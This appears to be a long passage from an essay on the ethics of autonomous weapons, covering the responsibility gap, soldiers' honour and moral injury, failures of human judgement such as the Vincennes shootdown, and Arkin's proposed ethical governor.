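The standard example in philosophy comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge when the aircraft is autonomous.

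Charging the programmers would be fair if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make some choices they did not predict. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do once the children have left their care.

The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails as machines become more autonomous, because a shell does not choose its target. If the aircraft does choose, the commander would be punished for a decision they did not control.

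The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and whose suffering would be a serious wrong if it were innocent. A machine like that would count as a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine kills wrongly and no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Simply declaring the commander responsible would be unjust to the commander, so officers have their own reason to object, besides any duty to the victims. Keeping a person in the loop may not remove the problem. For example, a pilot might shoot down an aircraft because software had wrongly marked it as hostile.

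### Can the commander answer for it?

Sparrow likens the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill, and Simpson and Müller hold that Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is itself wrong, and whoever does it is responsible for what follows. By the same reasoning, an army that deploys a machine with poor judgement is responsible for its unjust killings.

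*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) challenges the idea of a responsibility gap more directly, arguing that it is incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine's decisions are not genuine, the obvious people to hold responsible are those who built and used it.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that a weapon acting far away, or long after its release, is still under command as long as an identifiable person directs it and is accountable for its behaviour. The commander would set out beforehand what the weapon may do, in a directive modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

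How fairly a commander can be held responsible for what a drone does depends on what goes wrong. In the earlier example, a commander releases drones for six hours to attack ships with a certain radar signature. If one drone sinks a ship whose crew have surrendered, the commander cannot claim to be surprised, because anyone who had studied the drones would know that they could not recognise a surrender. The commander chose to run that risk and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

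Suppose instead that a drone sinks a passenger ferry because a recent repair to the ferry's radar happened to make its signal resemble the warship's. The commander had checked the shipping traffic, the weapon had passed thorough tests, and the drone gave no warning. The commander can still report what happened, face an inquiry and lose the command, as a captain may when a ship runs aground while he is asleep. But a criminal conviction would punish someone who neither intended the deaths nor could have foreseen them.

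The ferry example is a weaker objection to autonomous weapons than it first appears, because a homing missile could make the same mistake and nobody would be a war criminal then either. Using a machine leaves a crime without a culprit only when a human in its place would have understood the situation and attacked anyway. Sparrow's example of the surrendering column meets that condition, but the aircraft he imagines has beliefs and values of its own and might even be avenging other robots. It is far more independent than the drones over Ukraine. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray.

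Simpson and Müller think that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand specified loads and floods. If it collapses under those conditions, an engineer, a user or an inspector is at fault. If a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. Governments could set a similar tolerance level for autonomous weapons, which might permit, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. Regulators would be to blame for failing to set a standard, engineers for failing to meet it and commanders for using the weapon outside its limits. But nobody would be to blame for the deaths that a proper standard allowed.

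Their test for a proper standard has two parts. Enemy civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes the machines than from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows.

This is a serious answer to Sparrow, but it moves much of the responsibility from the officer who orders an attack to the officials and engineers who approved the weapon. The answer depends on the quality of their work, which the auditors' survey of Pentagon AI projects gives some reason to doubt. Soldiers may also find a death that is no one's fault easier to accept as an accident than as part of a rate of such deaths that someone approved in advance.

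### Sharing the danger

The professional argument also draws on older ideas of honour, such as the belief that soldiers earn the right to kill by risking death themselves. The legal scholar Paul Kahn, whom Simpson and Müller discuss, ties combatants' right to injure each other to the risk they share.

A rule against killing without personal risk would forbid too much. Archers, gunners and submariners have long tried to strike from where the enemy could not strike back, and commanders have a duty not to waste their soldiers' lives. The rule would also apply to remotely piloted weapons as much as autonomous ones, since a pilot who steers a drone from another continent is as safe as an officer who releases one that steers itself.

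A better version is that if one side sends machines instead of soldiers, its troops are safe while civilians on the other side are still in danger. Simpson and Müller, building on an example by the philosopher James Lenman, imagine a population of 20 million people who face a deadly hazard.

| Response to the hazard | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
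| Equal protection | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protection at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Unequal protection | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Protection at a minority's expense saves more lives than equal protection, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if nobody had acted. Unequal protection makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think that replacing soldiers with machines can resemble unequal protection, by removing all of the risk to the soldiers and some of the risk to enemy civilians. This holds only if the machines endanger those civilians less than human troops would. Otherwise soldiers would be protecting themselves by sacrificing civilian lives, which is a much stronger objection on grounds of honour than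 the fact that they face no danger.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow argues that the least an army owes its enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that without this it treats them like vermin. He returned to the idea in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he defends the intuition that sending robots to kill people fails to respect their humanity, although he also thinks critics have underestimated the case for autonomous targeting.

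Lin finds some support in German law for the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity. In 2006 German judges overturned a law that let the military shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects. Software arguably goes further, since it handles people as numbers. But enemy soldiers are lawful targets, unlike the passengers, who were innocent. Lin also asks why a clean shot from a machine would be less dignified than a messy one from a person. The US delegation said that armed conflict violates human dignity whatever the weapon. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), a campaign account of the talks, says that Canada asked about the dignity of the people whom autonomous weapons might save.

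An argument from respect, unlike one from shared danger, could distinguish an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one, because a pilot who has watched a man for an hour can decide to spare him. But it is unclear what respect requires. If someone must have considered the particular person who dies, much ordinary artillery fire does not meet that standard, because gunners often shell a position without knowing who is there. If accepting responsibility for the death is enough, the commander of an autonomous weapon can often do that. It is also unclear how many soldiers share the concern, since few of the Australian cadets attached much importance to reducing harm to enemy combatants.

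### Moral injury

People who do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe to be wrong may suffer lasting distress, known as moral injury. It tends to involve guilt, shame and a loss of trust, and Alexander distinguishes it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which involves fear, flashbacks and constant alertness to danger. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term after treating Vietnam veterans, emphasised betrayal by someone in legitimate authority.

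Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, suggests that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. But he believes that someone should bear the moral burden of killing, and worries about what sort of people would hand it to a machine.

Alexander doubts that operators would escape remorse so easily. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and still feels remorse. An officer whose weapon killed a family might feel the same even after being cleared by an inquiry. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and, in rare cases, risked their lives to protect them. Operators might likewise come to feel that an autonomous weapon's actions were partly their own. Losing the authority to stop a wrongful attack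 could itself harm them.

The closest evidence comes from the crews of remotely piloted drones. Alexander cites one study that found no significant difference in mental-health diagnosis rates between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and a review that reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Distance alone evidently does not protect people from psychological harm. But drone crews watch their targets closely and fire the weapons themselves, whereas an officer who releases an autonomous weapon may never see whom it kills.

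Nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would cause more moral injury or less, so concern for soldiers' mental health is a weak reason to oppose them. Moral injury also matters to the professional argument because a soldier who can feel guilt over a killing answers to their own conscience as well as to a court, while a machine answers to neither. Still, an army can hardly justify exposing its soldiers to lasting harm just so that someone is troubled by killing.

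### The medal for drone crews

Americans have already argued about whether people who fight remotely deserve the same honour as other soldiers. In February 2013, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators and cyber specialists whose work had a direct effect on combat. Recipients did not have to show valour or face physical danger. Yet the medal ranked above the Bronze Star, which troops can earn for heroism under fire, and the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed by the enemy.

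Veterans' groups and members of Congress protested. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, ordered a review in March and cancelled the medal in April. He planned to replace it with a small device that troops could attach to existing medals, and in 2016 the Pentagon introduced one shaped like an R, for "remote".

Much of the protest concerned the medal's rank. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, for example, accepted that distant operators affected the battlefield but thought medals for direct combat should mean more. The dispute is good evidence that soldiers connect honour with danger. It is also evidence that the profession can accept people who face none.

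Drone crews had a claim to that place because they still made decisions about killing and lived with the results. Alexander quotes a former wing commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a centre of American drone operations, who said that the fighting was really 18 inches away, not 8,000 miles. It is less clear whom an army would decorate for a successful attack by an autonomous weapon. The commander might deserve credit for releasing it wisely, but nobody would have chosen the target. The drone precedent suggests that soldiers can adapt to fighting without shared danger, but it does not show whether they could adapt to no longer deciding whom to kill.

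### Values, status and jobs

A sceptic could say that the appeal to military identity, like the quarrel over the medal's rank, is meant to protect status and jobs. The services do sometimes protect established ways of fighting. In 2008 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, complained that getting more surveillance aircraft, including drones, to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth".

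The charge of self-interest fits some objectors poorly. MacBride had been out of the army for 13 years when he wrote his essay. The Australian cadets surveyed by Galliott and Wyatt had their careers ahead of them, yet job displacement was among the risks that mattered least to them. People may not admit that they fear for their jobs, so the cadets' answers do not disprove the charge. But a self-interested motive would not make the argument unsound. Surgeons benefit from rules that stop untrained people from operating, and those rules are still sensible.

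The cadets' answers raise more doubt about whether the argument expresses what soldiers in general believe. They called a clash with service values unimportant more often than any other risk. Most still gave it at least some importance, and as trainees they were still learning those values. They took accountability more seriously, with nearly nine in ten rating it at least somewhat important. If these cadets are typical, more future officers support the demand that someone answer for each killing than support the appeal to military values. An armed force could meet much of that demand for accountability and still let machines choose some targets.

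## Why many officers trust human judgement, and how it fails

Accountability matters mostly after something has gone wrong. Many officers also want a person to choose the target because they believe a person is more likely than a machine to choose well, or to decide not to attack. They call this ability judgement, and the word covers several skills.

### What officers mean by judgement

Instead of relying on a soldier's judgement, an autonomous weapon applies a criterion that people set before they release it. The criterion may be a rule, such as "attack any vehicle with this radar signature", or a pattern that software has learned from examples. Either can be more consistent than a tired soldier, but officers who object to these weapons think any such criterion leaves out some important things.

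Soldiers may need context to judge a person's intent. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, imagines a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A criterion based on the child's posture would treat all four cases alike. A soldier might consider whether the other children have left the street, or what happened on that corner last week. Software could learn some of these cues if they appeared often enough in its training examples, though an enemy who knew the cues could fake them.

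A soldier can also notice that the situation has changed. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon at dawn to destroy armed pickup trucks in a valley, and by noon the militia that owns them has changed sides. The trucks still match the weapon's target criterion, but there is no longer a reason to attack them.

Doubting a report requires some thought about where it came from. If the second and third observers looked where the first told them to look, their agreement adds little. A weapon designed to wait until three sources agree would not account for this if it only counted sources.

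A soldier who is allowed to shoot, like the gunner under "weapons free", might still hold fire out of mercy, or because killing one man would turn a village against the army. A weapon that checks only whether a target is lawful would attack in either case.

Soldiers must also refuse orders that are clearly criminal. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, a few American soldiers refused to shoot villagers, though many others obeyed. A machine could reject certain kinds of order, but it would not detect that an order was criminal if it lacked the relevant facts, such as when the order is based on a false claim that everyone left in a village is a fighter. A commander who wanted a massacre could also have the software changed, whereas he would have to persuade human soldiers to take part.

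Defenders of autonomous weapons object that this describes soldiers at their best. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), an international lawyer, argues that critics of the weapons all assume that humans perceive the world accurately and understand it rationally. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the moral problem is removing people from a role that has rested on human judgement, whether or not a machine "decides" as a person would. People can still perform that role badly, so it matters how well officers judge in practice.

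### The firefight that Ramos got wrong

Ramos defends human judgement by describing a failure of his own. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Three platoons had landed on a high ridgeline at night to hunt fighters in a network of camps. By daylight they had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet.

Twenty hours into a firefight that would last 27, smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge, and Ramos could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their powerful scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Because all the reports agreed, Ramos gave permission to fire.

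They fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call, and then immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He made this mistake even though he had air support, working radios and elite troops.

Ramos thinks software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and concludes that machines should inform such a decision but not make it, at least in close combat on the ground.

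The firefight supports the first half of that conclusion. Ramos was relying on reports he could not easily check, and a system that tracked friendly troops might have warned him. The firefight gives little support to the second half, because a person made the decision and got it wrong. It also does not show that a machine would have done better, since a weapon programmed to fire when the same intercepts and sightings matched would presumably have fired too.

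His case for keeping the decision human therefore depends on his general account of ground combat. He argues that little in the sky confuses sensors, whereas in a ruined street civilians move unpredictably and fighters hide among them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and others expect more data and computing power to solve this problem. Ramos thinks they cannot, because software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned and produces probabilities, without understanding the scene.

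This may be right about intent, but the mistake in Khowst was about who was at a location, and a machine could help establish that without understanding anyone's motives. Software that works with probabilities won't necessarily make worse decisions than a soldier, who is also guessing from incomplete evidence. To compare them, Ramos would need to know how often each makes mistakes in similar fighting.

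The episode fits a more limited role for machines. Software could be allowed to block an attack when it detects friendly troops, but not to start one. A person would still have to decide on every attack, but a faulty block could leave soldiers unable to defend themselves.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean and in structured airspace. His objection is mainly about where these weapons can work, which makes it narrower than that of the Canadian veteran John MacBride, who appeals to the humanity and morality of soldiers.

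Someone still has to judge whether a particular stretch of sea or sky is simple enough. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process, and not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. That process would include deciding whether to use the weapon in a certain place at all.

### A girl with a radio and a false alarm

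The most famous examples of good judgement involve people who held back. Paul Scharre, the former Ranger, tells two of them in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

In 2004 Scharre was with a sniper team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl about five or six years old came up from a village with two goats. She walked slowly around the soldiers and kept glancing at them. They heard a chirping sound, which they later realised came from a radio she was using to report their position. They let her leave. Fighters came soon afterwards, and after a gun battle the team had to call for extraction.

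Scharre argues that the girl was a lawful target, because the laws of war set no minimum age for taking part in hostilities. Yet when the soldiers discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her. He believes a machine programmed to attack lawful targets would have killed her.

During the encounter, the soldiers did not know about the radio, so uncertainty may explain some of their restraint. Their later conversation is better evidence, because by then they knew what the girl had been doing. Designers could program a weapon not to attack anyone who looks like a child, which would have protected her. Fighters could exploit this rule by sending more children, but they can already do the same against soldiers who spare children.

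Scharre's other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov doubted it because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar operators saw nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarms.

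A machine programmed to rely on the satellite would have passed on the warning. But once someone has thought of Petrov's reasons, they are easy to turn into a rule to distrust a small launch that radar does not confirm. His contribution was to think of them under pressure, when nobody had written the rule. His job was to decide whether to believe a warning system, not to control a weapon, so the case more directly supports having a person check a machine's output than having a person choose each target.

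Both stories show that people can exercise restraint, but not how often they do. Stories of restraint that ended well are more likely to reach the public. A soldier who spared a scout and then lost friends in the attack she directed might prefer not to talk about it, and so might a soldier who shot the child. If an officer had dismissed a real nuclear attack as a false alarm, he might not have survived to tell anyone. Statistics on soldiers' misconduct, where they exist, are a better guide to usual behaviour than a few remarkable cases.

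Scharre himself gives a counterexample. Three weeks before Petrov doubted the false alarm, others in the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

### Whose judgement troops trust

Soldiers trust some human decision-makers more than others. American troops who call in air strikes, for example, tended to prefer a pilot in the cockpit to one flying a drone remotely.

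*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes the research behind this finding. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 people from all the American services. Some were controllers, who direct the strikes, and others were observers, who help to locate targets. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which early participants lead researchers to later ones.

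The participants said which aircraft they would prefer in various scenarios. Their preference for a pilot on board was strongest when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. Almost 90% preferred crewed aircraft in those conditions, according to the original article as quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018).

Many wanted a pilot with "skin in the game". In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Askonas and Howard (2018) summarise the conclusion that crewed aircraft inspire a "warm fuzzy" feeling of comfort and drones do not. They also repeat a view the researchers had heard, that drone pilots are coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below.

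Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not find the level of confidence needed to produce trust. Service in Iraq or Afghanistan made no significant difference to people's preferences, and neither did experience controlling an armed drone in combat.

On average, only 20% of the strikes that participants had controlled involved drones. Participants for whom that share was larger were slightly more favourable to drones, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time if experience had no effect. For participants who had more contact than average with drone crews, the corresponding figure was about 11%. Experience may increase trust, but the study does not establish that it does.

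Anderson and colleagues, a group of nine that included senior drone pilots, objected strongly to the survey. They pointed out that observers are not certified to control air strikes, so their preferences should not be counted as controllers' preferences. Roughly half of Marine Corps controllers are themselves crew members of piloted aircraft and may favour those aircraft. The survey also did not identify which respondents were special operations troops, who tended to have the most experience with drones.

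They also cited combat records from the battle against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, where over 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly troops at significant risk. Some landed within 25 metres of the troops. Anderson and colleagues argue that controllers choose an aircraft by what it can do. A fighter's bombs may be too large to use beside friendly troops in a city, whereas a Reaper can wait overhead for hours and fire a smaller missile.

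These records show that troops were willing to use drones in dangerous conditions, which is how Macdonald and Schneider define trust. But a controller can use a drone because it has the right missile and still wish the pilot were overhead. Much of the fighting took place after the survey closed, so troops may have distrusted drones in 2014 and changed their minds later. Macdonald and Schneider accept that their results reflect one point in time and that they did not test whether troops' beliefs about drones were correct.

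CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a think-tank reply, attributes some of the distrust to the narrow "soda straw" view through a drone's camera, and predicts that troops will trust better drones. Better equipment is less likely to satisfy troops who want a pilot to share their danger, and an autonomous weapon could not meet that wish at all. It is not clear that sharing the danger makes anyone's judgement more accurate.

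### What the Vincennes displayed and what its crew believed

Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser Vincennes had a great deal personally at stake on 3 July 1988. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed about 290 people.

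The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
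|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet at missile launch | A descent, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | A gradual rise to about 385 knots | A rise to about 445 knots |
| Identification code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100 |
| Course | Inside a commercial air corridor 20 nautical miles wide | A turn out of the flight path to attack |
| Type of aircraft | No automatic identification | An Iranian F-14 fighter |

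The identification codes come from a transponder, a device that answers a radio signal from the ground or from another craft. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and American intelligence had linked code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was sending only Mode III.

An operator did briefly see the other code, on a separate device. He had pointed the device at the airfield and had to adjust it by hand to follow a moving aircraft. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and someone attached that label to the airliner on the large displays.

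The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. In the last minutes the tactical information coordinator, who was passing aircraft reports to the command team, repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The readout on his own console would have shown it climbing. He had no doubt that an F-14 was coming towards the ship, and medical officers who assisted the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress misperceive information that contradicts what they expect.

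The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but did not. He knew the people making the reports and considered them reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have come to believe this independently. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude in real time.

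Some people did doubt the identification. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, two crew members recalled identifying it as a scheduled airliner. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat, partly because of its distance from his ship and because no military radar signals were detected from it. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle, and he was considering the danger to his own ship.

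Rogers had shown some restraint. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers waited because he too had no radar signals to confirm an F-14. The aircraft kept coming and did not answer repeated warnings. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the fight against the gunboats during that time.

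Three senior officers, all judging members of their own armed forces, disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation, Crowe thought it unlikely that any single piece of information would have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, but he found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel.

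The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows how far the crew's mistaken beliefs had spread. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor.

*What is Human in Judgment?* later made the opposite error, claiming that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official investigation does not support that. An operator first classified the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew then changed this to F-14. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The system's altitude data were right, but it never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

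The shootdown is strong evidence that trained people can misread correct information under stress, but much weaker evidence that an autonomous weapon would have spared the passengers. Crowe pointed out that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A weapon programmed to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings could have fired without misreading anything. One programmed to spare any aircraft climbing in a commercial corridor would have saved the airliner, but an attacker could have used the same corridor.

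The setting also raises a problem for Ramos's exception. The Vincennes was at sea, and the airliner was following an established route in the structured airspace where he thinks autonomous weapons may work. But 18 commercial routes crossed the Persian Gulf, covering at least half of its navigable waters, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used them. Radar could easily track each aircraft without showing what its pilot intended.

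The Vincennes had the arrangement that Ramos recommends for ground combat, in which a machine supplies information and a person makes the decision. Crowe's proposed remedies kept that arrangement. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, especially ones that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fired.

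## The claim that machines may decide better

Some people instead conclude from disasters like the Vincennes that machines may decide better than people. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and co-wrote the 2007 survey on lethal robots. He does not expect the machines to be perfect. They would only have to behave better than people, and he thinks people behave badly enough in battle to make that possible.

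### Why a machine might wait

Arkin argues that soldiers sometimes commit war crimes because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about the death of a friend. Engineers can build a machine without fear or anger, and without a drive to survive, so that it can wait when a target is uncertain, even at the risk of its own destruction. It could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person, and it need not stick to a first impression as the crew of the Vincennes did. Arkin concludes that if engineers could also build in the legal limits, the machine could eventually follow the law more reliably than a soldier.

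A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car that does not slow down. He may die if he waits and the car is carrying a bomb, but if he shoots, he may kill a family whose brakes have failed. A robot could let the car come right up to it, because an army can replace a robot. This does not help if troops are standing just behind the robot.

A remotely controlled robot could wait too, since its operator is also safe. Most of the benefit at the checkpoint therefore comes from removing the soldier from danger, which does not require the machine to decide. Better sensors could also inform a human decision. Arkin also suggests that robots could watch their human teammates and report crimes, but an unarmed robot could do that. His case for autonomy depends more on anger, bias and speed, because a remote operator can still be vengeful or misread a screen. Arkin points out that abuses have occurred with Predator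 and Reaper drones even though people were controlling them.

Software would remove only some of the causes of civilian deaths that Arkin lists. Revenge, frustration and pleasure in killing are motives of individual soldiers, but genocide, the punishment of a population and pressure for a high body count are often policies that leaders choose. A machine can carry out a policy of massacre even if, as Arkin writes, the thinking behind it is alien to artificial intelligence.

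Arkin also counts soldiers' reluctance to fight among their failings. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's published interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since doubted Marshall's figures. If the figures are even roughly right, many soldiers hold back from killing, and an army of machines would lack that restraint.

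### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's most detailed evidence is an American military survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) explains that the Army Surgeon General's office set up the team at the request of the commanding general in Iraq. The team assessed soldiers and Marines there between 28 August and 3 October 2006, and for the first time in this series of surveys it asked about battlefield ethics. Arkin quotes these results from its report:

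| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

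About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. About a third had insulted civilians, according to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or obtain important information.

The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger matters. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and of those who showed signs of a mental health problem. Some of this may be because soldiers who see more fighting also meet more civilians in tense situations.

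However, none of the figures Arkin quotes measures how often troops unlawfully killed someone, which is the rate an autonomous weapon would have to beat. The mistreatment figure covers kicks and broken property, and many of the others measure attitudes. When the Army released the results, officials stressed that the troops were not acting on their views about torture. But some troops may have concealed what they had done, so the true rate of mistreatment could be higher than 10%.

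The Army responded by revising its training to put more emphasis on battlefield ethics, as the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports. In May 2007, General David Petraeus, then commander of the forces in Iraq, wrote to his troops and urged them to respect human dignity, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* (2007).

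There was room for such efforts to work, because a third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers had not agreed that their leaders made it clear they must not mistreat civilians. A fair test would therefore compare a future machine with well-trained, well-led soldiers, since an army could improve training and leadership without delegating decisions to machines.

### How the ethical governor would check an attack

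Arkin's laboratory designed and simulated a piece of software, the ethical governor, that would check each attack an autonomous weapon proposed. Its name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In the case of the truck beside the farmhouse, it would work roughly like this:

1. The weapon's other software turns sensor data into statements, such as "this is an enemy truck" and "there is a house 40 metres away".
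2. The governor compares the statements with prohibitions taken from the laws of war. If the attack would break one of them, the weapon may not fire.
3. It looks for an instruction in the rules of engagement to attack this kind of target in this area. Without one, the weapon may not fire even if no prohibition applies.
4. It estimates the damage from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the option that would harm civilians least. If every option would do more harm than people have allowed for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
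5. If the attack passes all these checks, the governor gives permission to fire.

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a second component, the responsibility advisor. It is meant to make clear to the people who send out the weapon what they are authorising and that they are responsible for it.

The governor's great strength is that it forbids firing unless it finds a reason to permit it, whereas a tired or frightened soldier may fire unless he or she finds a reason not to. The governor could also veto attacks that people had ordered, the limited role that Ramos's firefight suggests for machines.

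But the governor can only apply its rules to the statements it receives. If the recognition software labels a farmer's truck as an enemy vehicle, the farmer will still die even if every later step works perfectly. For the fourth step, someone must also decide in advance how much civilian harm to accept for each kind of target.

Arkin acknowledged most of this. His list of "daunting problems" included telling combatants from non-combatants, translating the law into a form machines can use, and making clear who is responsible. He called the work very preliminary and thought it too early to tell whether it would succeed.

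### Officers who expect machines to do better

Petraeus now sees a larger role for machines. In October 2026, the former Army officer and CIA director said that machines could sometimes make targeting decisions better than people, NDTV reported. He said commanders set specific criteria for an attack, such as "95 per cent certain, no civilians", and trust people to apply them. He argued that if people can earn that trust, machines can too, at least for certain tasks, though they would need proper programming and strict rules of engagement. He also said that training them to make the right decisions in war would become increasingly difficult.

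Petraeus also said, "You can never take human judgment out of this." The two positions are consistent if human judgement means setting the criteria. He could then accept a weapon that selects its own targets, which American policy allows but supporters of meaningful human control reject. If he meant that a person must approve each attack, he was describing a decision-support system. His reported remarks fit either interpretation.

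Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who once commanded a light infantry company, are professors at the Army War College. They published three articles in September 2024, beginning with War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, in which they call the superiority of human intuition a "dangerous assumption".

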